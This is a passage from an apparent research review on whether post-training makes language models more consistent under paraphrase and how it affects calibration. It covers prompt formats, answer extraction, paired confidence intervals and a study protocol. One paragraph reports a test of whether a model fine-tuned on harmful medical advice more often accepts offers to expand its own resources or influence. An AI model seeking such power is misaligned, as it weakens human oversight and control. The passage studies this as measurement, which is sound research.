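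It also helps to record what kind of change each paraphrase makes, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Across the five kinds of paraphrase in Chataigner and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ fell by an average of only 0.12% relative to the original wording, but it rose by 1.92% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms.

### Choosing prompts that both models can answer

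Given a bare question, a base model may write more questions instead of an answer, so researchers usually give it worked examples (a few questions with their answers) or a statement to complete. An assistant has been trained on a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, uses worked examples for base models because a bare prompt would make it hard to tell missing knowledge from a failure to understand the format. It gives post-trained models no examples.

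Worked examples do not remove every difference between a base model and its post-trained version. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of base Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, which closed much of the gap to the post-trained version. The base model still wrote its reasoning in the required numbered steps at most 22% of the time.

Many comparisons give each model the format that suits it. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), base models complete a statement, while post-trained models answer a direct question, inside a chat template if they have one. This may get the best performance from each model, but it means the wording and format differ as well as the training.

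Prompting both models in plain text is not neutral either. *LLM DNA* (2025) identifies related models from their outputs. Its method was 1–3% more accurate without the chat template, and the paper argues that leaving the template out makes comparison with base models fairer. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered accuracy on mathematics problems for all six models tested. But *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) warns that a shared completion prompt could put post-trained models at a disadvantage. Its follow-up experiment tested 21 post-trained models using their own templates.

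The remedy is to test the post-trained model in both formats and, if possible, the base model too. Suppose this gives the following levels of top-answer agreement (the figures are invented):

| | Completion format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained model | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Agreement rises from 0.60 for the base model to 0.80 for the post-trained model when each uses its usual format. When both use the completion format, the gain is 0.08. The other 0.12 appears when the post-trained model uses the chat format. Training also produced this 0.12, since the base model gains nothing from the chat template. But a stable preference should persist when the format changes, so only the 0.08 could be evidence of one.

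*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used this design to compare how well the probabilities from 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games. Every prompt ended with unfinished JSON, so that the next token should be the decision. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. When both models received the same format, the base model still predicted better more often, but the ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 with plain text and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template.

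*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Post-trained Qwen2.5 models followed a reference ranking more closely than their base models both with and without the template, but for two of them the average margin was much larger with it.

Whether a model reasons before answering is also part of the format, and a comparison made only with reasoning on or only with it off could miss a change or misjudge its size. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and tested whether the model still declined offers to expand its own resources or influence. With reasoning on, it declined 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a difference too small to detect. With reasoning off, the difference was 30 points.

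The format problem is smaller when both checkpoints are assistants. An SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it normally share a chat template, so a researcher can give them identical prompts.

### Extracting the answers

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues asked how much prompt sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven assistants: four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three with free-form answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). Each benchmark had twelve prompt templates, which differed in features such as the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format.

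For the open models, conventional scoring of the multiple-choice tests compared the likelihoods of the options. For NarrativeQA and MATH, it compared the text of the response with the reference answer. In the alternative method, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the reference answer and the response, and judged whether the two answers matched.

The choice of scoring method made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates, which measures how similar the order of the four open models was from one template to another, rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

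Likelihood scoring can go wrong with one of the templates, which specifies a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". If a scorer compares the probabilities of the option labels immediately after the prompt, it measures them where the model would normally write "I".

However, changing from likelihood scoring to the judge also replaces a forced choice with free text, so the fall from 0.28 to 0.005 combines two effects. The MATH results separate them because both methods there score generated text. A parser that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge, so good extraction rules can be enough without a judge.

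Rigid scoring explains most of the spread in accuracy across prompt templates in Hua and colleagues' study, but individual answers still depended on the template. This is a narrower conclusion than theirs, which is that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. In their human check, annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. At least one template changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those on GPQA Diamond. Even for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 7 of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong. Greedy decoding rules out random sampling as the cause, although annotators may have made some mistakes.

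The study also provides little evidence about paraphrase consistency across post-training. The templates changed the instructions around each question, not the question itself. The scores measured only correctness, and the study included no base models.

A lenient judge could hide real differences, for example by accepting both "Khartoum" and "Sudan" as the place where the Niles meet. In Hua and colleagues' check, the judge agreed closely with the annotators overall (kappa of 0.92) but less well on NarrativeQA (0.67). Judges are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, with two equivalent instructions for each. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks beyond the judges' ordinary variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that rewording the judge's prompt reversed the majority verdict on several of the ten questions it tested.

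Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same for both versions. The errors probably differ between a base model and an assistant, because a base model may give the right answer and then continue with unrelated text. A researcher should therefore check the judge's verdicts by hand, separately for each checkpoint.

Extraction rules can also fail when a paraphrase changes the form of the answer. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested 150 requests with five variants each on five small models at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the variants often led the models to reply in conversational prose. About 22% of the responses to these variants contained the correct label. Liu and Meng describe the other 78% as outside the set of allowed answers, but that figure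 may include some wrong labels, since the two percentages leave no room for them elsewhere.

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measured whether labels agreed separately from whether responses followed the required format. Eight open assistants of about 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and were told to answer in JSON. Each assistant ran one original prompt and three paraphrases, three times each. For Qwen2.5-7B, the labels under the original and one paraphrase matched for 94% of articles, but both responses contained valid JSON for only 31%. For 98% of articles, all three runs of the original prompt produced valid JSON, so sampling cannot explain the drop. A program that accepted only valid JSON would have made the model look severely inconsistent, even though its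 labels hardly changed.

The results for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct show why repeated runs of one prompt are a necessary control. The model gave the same label in all three runs of the original prompt for only 34% of articles, so its low agreement across wordings, 20% to 35%, is not in itself evidence of sensitivity to paraphrase. It produced JSON in all three runs for 35% of articles, so many of the mismatches were probably responses without a readable label.

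Researchers also have to decide how to handle unreadable answers. Leaving them out can make a base model look more consistent than it is, because the questions it answers in the right form may be the easy ones. Counting them as disagreements makes post-training appear to increase consistency when it may only have taught the model a tidier format. It is best to report the share of unreadable answers and calculate agreement both ways. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* takes a similar precaution by treating the variation between runs as undefined, rather than zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid responses to a question. This prevents refusals from looking like perfect stability.

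Token probabilities can hide the same problem. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.006 and "no" 0.004. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 60% and 40%, even though the model would write something else 99% of the time. Shapira and colleagues therefore excluded any pair of models if either one gave the possible decisions less than 80% of the probability on average.

### Estimating the error of the difference

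In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) describes two sources of noise in test scores, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, if two models each solve about half and a researcher compares only their averages, the difference must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

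Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels this shared difficulty. The same applies to consistency if some questions produce unstable answers at both checkpoints.

In this invented example, a researcher asks two checkpoints ten yes-or-no questions, each in five wordings. Top-answer agreement is 1.0 if all five answers to a question match, 0.6 if one differs and 0.4 if two differ.

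| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| After | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.246. The standard error of their mean is 0.246/√10 = 0.078, and with ten questions a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side:

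0.16 ± 2.26 × 0.078 = −0.02 to 0.34

The interval includes zero, so the apparent gain could be due to chance. Without pairing, the standard error would be 0.110. If forty questions had given the same mean and spread, the paired interval would run from 0.08 to 0.24, which would be clear evidence of a gain.

The calculation uses one difference per question because answers to paraphrases of the same question are related. Treating all fifty prompts as independent would make the interval too narrow. When a score has no simple formula for its interval, researchers can resample whole questions. They draw ten questions at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keep each question's wordings and both checkpoints' answers together. They then recalculate the mean difference, repeat this thousands of times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

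In the example, resampling gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.3. This just excludes zero because the method tends to give intervals that are too narrow with so few questions. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that resamples in this way and also corrects for multiple comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a regression model that extends paired comparison to more than two models.

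A pilot study can show how many questions are needed. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors as the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 0.22 in the example. Detecting a change of 0.05 with the same spread would take (2.8 × 0.246/0.05)² ≈ 190 questions. If a study finds no significant change, Kaplan also uses a 90% interval to report how large a change is still consistent with the data. For example, an interval from −0.02 to 0.04 would make a change of more than 0.04 in either direction unlikely.

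These intervals do not cover every source of variation. Resampling questions accounts for some of the variation from wording if each question has its own paraphrases, but not if the same few templates frame every question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses simulations to show that error from the choice of prompt and judge does not shrink as the number of questions grows. A study with shared templates should therefore resample the templates too, and it needs more than two or three of them.

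Randomness in sampling is easier to control. Greedy decoding removes it, as *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) notes. Researchers who sample instead need several answers per wording, and the amount of noise depends on what they measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in fluency.

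Kaplan checked for such noise by sampling every model version twice and comparing it with itself. For one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Scores for the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances, so both checkpoints should run on the same instance.

The last source is the training seed, the random starting point of a training run. When Kaplan repeated the training on entirely harmful advice with a second seed, the effect on Qwen3.5-9B was 12.4 percentage points instead of 12.1. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs varied by 0.3 points, about as much as repeated tests of a single checkpoint. Both results come from single stages of training, and a full post-training pipeline could vary more. Developers usually publish checkpoints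 from only one run, so even a precise interval applies to those checkpoints, not to the training method in general.

### A short protocol

1. Choose checkpoints immediately before and after the training stage of interest. Before testing, fix the main score and the smallest change that would matter, and use a pilot to set the number of questions.
2. Write at least five wordings per question and label the kind of change in each. Have two people check the meaning independently, and discard any wording they disagree about.
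3. Give both checkpoints identical prompts. If one is a base model, use a completion format with the same worked examples for both, then test the post-trained model again in its chat format. Keep the decoding settings, reasoning setting and server the same.
4. Extract answers with a rule that can find a label inside prose. Count unreadable answers separately, and check at least 50 extracted answers from each checkpoint by hand without knowing which checkpoint produced them.
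5. Calculate top-answer agreement for each question, together with accuracy or the share of "yes" answers. Repeat one wording several times to measure the variation that sampling causes.
6. Subtract the earlier score from the later one for each question, and calculate a 95% interval by resampling whole questions. Run the same analysis on two sets of answers from a single checkpoint, where the true difference is zero.
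7. Report the result for each prompt format and each kind of paraphrase. To attribute a change to the training method, repeat the training with several seeds and include a control run without the ingredient under study.

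## Does post-training make answers to factual and task questions more consistent?

Instruction tuning often makes small models less sensitive to the wording of an instruction. The effect is smaller or absent in some larger models that were already fairly consistent. By one score, POSIX, assistants are often more sensitive to paraphrase than their base models. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which raises agreement between answers even when a model remains just as sensitive to wording. Most of the experiments either stop at SFT or compare a base model with a finished assistant, and none isolates the effect of preference training.

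### LLaMA-7B and ten tuned versions

Fierro and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B and its ten instruction-tuned versions on three benchmarks. On MMLU, they asked the same questions under three different instructions and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. On ParaRel, they measured how often the top answers to paraphrases matched. On BECEL, a set of classification tasks, they fine-tuned each model on each task, then checked whether its answers stayed the same when the input was reworded.

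| Measure (%, or points for the gap) | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 31.1 | 33.6 to 45.3 |
| MMLU gap between instructions | 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| ParaRel accuracy | 71.8 | 69.6 to 73.6 |
| ParaRel consistency | 81.9 | 80.5 to 84.8 |
| BECEL consistency under paraphrase | 84.7 | 84.8 to 89.4 |

All ten tuned versions had a smaller gap on MMLU. However, LLaMA-7B's gap was only 1.6 points before tuning, and its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On ParaRel, six of the ten versions improved by only 1.9 to 2.9 points, and the other four did not change significantly. Fierro and colleagues counted a difference as significant if it was larger than 1.4 points, the standard deviation of LLaMA-7B's score across three prompt contexts.

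Their explanation draws on earlier research that described how a model recalls a fact in three steps. The model gathers information about the subject, passes the relation (such as "was born in") to the end of the prompt, and extracts the answer there through its attention layers. To examine the first step, Fierro and colleagues identified the 50 vocabulary tokens most strongly associated with the model's internal state at the subject's last token. They counted how many of these occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share was higher in every tuned version than in LLaMA-7B.

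They found no evidence that the tuned models represented the relation any better. ParaRel's paraphrases reword the relation but keep the subject the same. If the account is right, the tuned models became more consistent because they recalled more about the subject under every wording, not because they got better at recognising that two wordings mean the same thing.

The account fits some models less well. The versions tuned on the OASST1 and CoT datasets also recalled more about the subject than LLaMA-7B but were no more consistent. Fierro and colleagues attribute this to weaker extraction in the third step. Extraction rates correlated with consistency among the tuned versions (0.65 to 0.92 in layers 13 to 21), yet LLaMA-7B had one of the highest rates. The explanation therefore relies on one factor for the base model and another for some of the tuned versions, and the researchers did not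 test either by altering the mechanism.

They also acknowledge that they prompted the base and tuned models differently, using the most natural format for each. They expected other prompts to change the exact figures only slightly, but a slight change could matter when the largest gain on ParaRel is 2.9 points.

### Assistants that are more sensitive than their base models

Chatterjee and colleagues compared four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their assistant versions, using POSIX, which measures how much the probability of a response changes when the prompt changes. The prompts were multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, they made 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with a different template (the layout around the question). Each cell in the table gives the base model's score first and the assistant's second. Lower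 scores mean less sensitivity to prompt changes.

| Model | MMLU, paraphrase | MMLU, template | Alpaca, paraphrase | Alpaca, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.16 → 0.14 | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.66 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.11 → 0.13 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 → 0.13 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.19 → 0.83 | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.28 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.19 |

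The assistants were more sensitive to paraphrase in seven of the eight comparisons, but less sensitive to the template in six. Whether post-training appears to make a model more robust can therefore depend on whether a study paraphrases its prompts or changes only their template.

Worked examples in the prompt also change the comparison. With no examples, Llama 2's chat model was slightly less sensitive to paraphrased MMLU questions than its base model, with sensitivity scores of 0.14 and 0.16. With one example, the chat model's score fell to 0.06 and the base model's to 0.04, so the base model was then less sensitive. A base model's sensitivity probably comes partly from prompts that leave the task unclear, and a single example can remove much of that ambiguity.

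The assistants had gone through both instruction tuning and preference training. To separate the effects of the two, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, with no preference training afterwards.

| Model and test | Base | FLAN only | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MMLU, paraphrase | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
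| Llama 2, MMLU, template | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2, Alpaca, paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, MMLU, paraphrase | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Mistral, MMLU, template | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Mistral, Alpaca, paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

They conclude that the assistants were mostly less sensitive than the FLAN-only models, except to changes of template on MMLU. They suggest that FLAN gave its models an advantage there because it contains many multiple-choice questions in varied templates. But the figures also show an exception for paraphrased open-ended requests, and it is large for Llama 2. That model's figure barely changed with FLAN tuning, at 0.27, but was 0.66 for the chat version. Preference training or the other instruction data used for the chat version could be the cause, and the experiment does not separate the two.

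Instruction tuning can also raise POSIX without any preference training. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five base models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets. Conventional instruction tuning trains the model to predict the tokens of the response but not those of the prompt. They tried 35 combinations of weights on prompt and response tokens, and the conventional setting had the lowest POSIX in only 1 of 15 pairings of model and dataset. This is weak evidence against the conventional setting, since any one of 35 settings would rarely come first by chance. A more informative comparison is with the base models, which conventional tuning often made more sensitive. It did so for Llama 3 8B with all three datasets. Lower weights on response tokens gave lower sensitivity.

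The same study then trained all 525 models with DPO, but it reported POSIX only for the instruction-tuned models and evaluated the DPO models only on general benchmarks. Its results therefore don't show the effect of preference training on its own.

### Why another score points the other way

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports more favourable results. Its comparisons draw on 50 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Almost all the assistants were less sensitive to prompt changes than their base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Both results held for paraphrases and for small format changes. The paper attributes the assistants' lower sensitivity to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it compares finished releases, so it cannot separate the effect of SFT from that of any preference training that followed.

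Unlike POSIX, its score is based on breaking the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from single words and combinations of words in the question and options. For example, "green" and "hand" together contribute the meaning "beginner", which neither word has alone. The score is the average change in these contributions from one prompt to another, relative to their size. It ranges from 0 to 2, and the 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the final answer stayed the same.

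Sharpening could explain much of the disagreement between the two scores. If training multiplies all log-odds by five, every contribution also grows fivefold, and a relative score stays the same. POSIX does not correct for this scaling, so it rises with sharpening, as in the example about compulsory voting. An assistant could therefore rely on the words of a question more consistently than its base model and still have a higher POSIX because it is more confident. No study has computed both scores on the same checkpoints to test this.

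There is some evidence that SFT does sharpen short answers. In Parikh's one-word tests, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the answer most common among other models first in 68% of categories. After SFT the share was still 68%, but that answer's portion of the probability had risen from 0.44 to 0.58. (The portion is relative to about six popular answers per category.)

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

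In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested each model before and after SFT with identical instructions and scoring, which avoided the problem of different prompts. The starting checkpoints were released assistants, so the study measures the effect of further SFT on one task, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 query-passage pairs and three random seeds. Each training run used one fixed instruction. Instruction A was short and asked whether the passage answers the query. Instruction B added a detailed definition that excluded passages merely on the same topic. Each model then ranked 100 candidate passages per query under ten reworded instructions, none identical to a training instruction. The ranking was based on how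 much more probable the label "Relevant" was than "Irrelevant". Choi scored the top ten passages with nDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, and measured instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of this score across the ten instructions.

| Model | | Before SFT | After SFT with A | After SFT with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mean score | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
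| Qwen3-4B | Mean score | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mean score | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| | Sensitivity | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

In the two smaller models, sensitivity fell by 54% to 71%, and all four confidence intervals exclude zero. The wordings that scored lowest before training improved most. For the 1.7B model trained with A, the score under the barest instruction, "Does the passage answer the query?", rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while the score under the wording that had worked best before training rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

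These reductions are better evidence of robustness than a rise in agreement would be. A ranking depends only on the order of the passages, so neither a general shift towards answering "Relevant" nor a uniform sharpening of the probabilities would change it.

The 8B model's sensitivity did not change reliably with either instruction. The estimated change was −0.0039 for A (interval −0.0151 to +0.0032) and +0.0063 for B (interval −0.0073 to +0.0166). The model had little room to improve, since its sensitivity before training was already lower than the 4B model's after training.

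The choice of training instruction did affect sensitivity at this size. Sensitivity was 0.0103 higher after training with B than with A (interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and the difference had the same sign with all three seeds. A third instruction, which also had a strict definition, gave almost the same result as B. Because the instructions differ in both length and detail, Choi does not say which property matters. One possible clue is that after training with B, the average score rose but the score under the barest instruction fell from 0.70 to 0.69.

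Model size and starting sensitivity do not fully explain the results. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-8B, but its interval for the difference between A and B includes zero. Mistral-7B had more room to improve than Qwen3-8B because it started with a higher sensitivity, 0.0174, but this fell only to 0.0165 with A and 0.0155 with B.

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) found that models depended more strongly on the wording of their training instructions. They recruited 36 graduate students to write new instructions for benchmark tasks, and tested five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 13 billion parameters with these and with instructions from the models' training data. The new instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the standard deviation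 across instructions rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points. That model also did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one, as long as both asked for the same form of answer.

On MMLU, however, the new instructions lowered scores by at most 2.2 points. Sun and colleagues found that the models represented the new MMLU instructions much like familiar ones, which probably explains the smaller drop. Such familiarity may also help explain the small MMLU gaps that Fierro and colleagues measured, since tuned models have often seen multiple-choice instructions like these.

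### Free answers and forced choices

Choi also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matches a shopping query, and tested it in two ways. With free generation, the model wrote its answer by greedy decoding. With forced choice, Choi compared the probabilities of the complete labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" and took the higher one. Mean accuracy was nearly the same under both methods, about 66% before training and 67% afterwards. The sensitivity figures gave opposite impressions:

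| Method | Before SFT | After SFT with instruction 1 | After SFT with instruction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training appeared to increase sensitivity when the model wrote its own answers, but not when it had to choose a label. More than 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors cannot explain the difference. One way the methods differ is that greedy decoding picks the most probable first token, while forced choice scores the whole label.

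The increase under free generation is uncertain. Choi gives no confidence intervals for these changes, and the ten test instructions included both training instructions. Each fine-tuned model scored highest on the instruction it had trained with, which widened the spread of its scores. Recalculated from the published average accuracies without that instruction, sensitivity falls from about 0.012 to 0.008 for the first model but still rises from about 0.012 to 0.015 for the second.

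### How accuracy raises agreement by itself

Correct answers to the same question agree with one another, so a model that learns to answer more questions correctly will usually become more consistent too. This effect can be large. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that Tülu 3.1 8B, an open assistant, scored 65.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after SFT and 82.2% after DPO. If the model's chance of being right were the same for every question and wording, and independent each time, both answers in a pair would be right in 0.659² = 43% of cases after SFT and 0.822² = 68% after DPO. Agreement on correct answers would rise this much even though wording had no effect at either checkpoint. On MMLU, where accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 63.8%, the same calculation gives a rise from 36% to 41%.

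Real questions vary in difficulty, so the actual figures would differ. Still, a study that finds higher agreement after DPO needs to show that the increase is larger than the gain in accuracy alone would produce.

The problem affects a striking recent result on paraphrases. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each paraphrase. They counted a paraphrase as solved if at least one of its 16 answers was right, and a problem as fragile if the model solved only one or two of its three paraphrases. They tested base models, versions they had fine-tuned on solutions written by other models (a form of SFT), and the developers' post-trained releases.

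| Model | Checkpoint | All three solved | At least one solved | Fragile, as a share of those solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 26% | 53% | 51% |
| | SFT | 58% | 75% | 23% |
| | Released | 84% | 89% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| | SFT | 65% | 81% | 20% |
| | Released | 87% | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base | 5% | 22% | 77% |
| | SFT | 21% | 46% | 54% |
| | Released | 20% | 45% | 56% |

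For both Qwen3 models, the share of problems solved under all three wordings rose steeply. But this share would rise with accuracy even if wording had no effect. Suppose each answer has a 5% chance of being right, and a paraphrase counts as solved if at least one of 16 answers is right. The model then solves a given paraphrase with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56, all three with probability 0.56³ = 0.18, and at least one with probability 0.91. So 81% of its solved problems would count as fragile, meaning solved under some wordings but not all. If the chance per answer rises to 30%, that figure drops to about 1%. The Qwen3 results show that the models became more reliable at solving the problems. Showing that wording also mattered less would require comparing the success rates on the three paraphrases of each problem.

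The three rows for each model are also not successive stages of one pipeline, because the developers did not build their releases on Li and colleagues' SFT versions. The released Qwen3 models of these sizes learned from the outputs and token probabilities of larger models, with no preference training. The released DeepSeek model had gone through GRPO with rewards for correct answers, starting from DeepSeek's own SFT checkpoint. It was no more consistent than Li and colleagues' SFT version. That counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more consistent across wordings, but it cannot show how GRPO changed the consistency of DeepSeek's own checkpoint.

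### What happens after SFT

The available stage-by-stage results come from tests other than paraphrase. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information from earlier in its prompt. The base model failed 194 of 400 attempts. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after RLVR. Parikh's one-word answers followed the same pattern. Some of the change at SFT comes from the model learning to answer at all.

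Further training on one task can also make a model worse at another. The same recall study followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of GRPO on programming problems. The share of items the model recalled correctly on a harder version of the test fell from 59% to 51%. Any measure of agreement on correct answers would tend to fall too.

DPO appears to matter more for long answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared the responses of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 to the same open-ended prompts after each stage. The distance in meaning between the two models' responses fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO, and then only to 0.164 after RLVR. Their wording also became more similar, while some habits of presentation, such as the use of headings and stock opening phrases, diverged. Preference training can evidently change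 what a model writes about a topic. But the result does not show whether it makes answers more consistent under paraphrase, because two models that respond similarly to one prompt may still be sensitive to its wording.

None of these studies tests both an SFT checkpoint and the DPO or RLHF checkpoint trained from it on paraphrased factual questions. The effect of preference training on factual consistency is therefore unknown, even for small open models. There is even less evidence on the largest commercial systems, whose earlier checkpoints are not public. The experiment would be fairly easy to run on open models. The SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are public, and both checkpoints in each pipeline can take the same prompts in the same chat format.

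## What happens to calibration between checkpoints?

Post-training usually makes small open models overconfident, meaning that their token probabilities are too high for how accurate their answers are. SFT and preference training can both contribute, and studies disagree about which does more harm. The effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones varies more, and some forms of training improve it. Calibration affects how to interpret a gain in consistency because an overconfident model repeats its answers more often, including the wrong ones.

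### Early evidence from GPT-4 and LLaMA

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that an assistant trained with RLHF looked very badly calibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. A temperature above 1 reverses sharpening, so RLHF had probably raised the model's confidence fairly evenly, without much change in which answers it was more confident about.

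OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the problem widely known. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Evidence on individual training stages therefore comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

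Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, looked at the stages separately. They tuned LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca (instructions with answers from a GPT model) or OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers). They measured ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, completing names in Wikipedia descriptions, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE. Alpaca raised it more than the more varied OpenAssistant data did, and extra passes over the data usually raised it further. RLHF after the Alpaca tuning caused no significant further increase, even after three passes over the data.

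This is weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration, because Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA had prevented most of the rise in expected calibration error (ECE) in their instruction-tuning runs, so it may have protected the model during RLHF too.

Confidence can also rise while calibration worsens without any post-training. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, trained GPT-2 models on a small text corpus and found that ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058 midway through training, while confidence increased. Later studies of post-training report much larger changes.

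### Confident errors in five pairs of models

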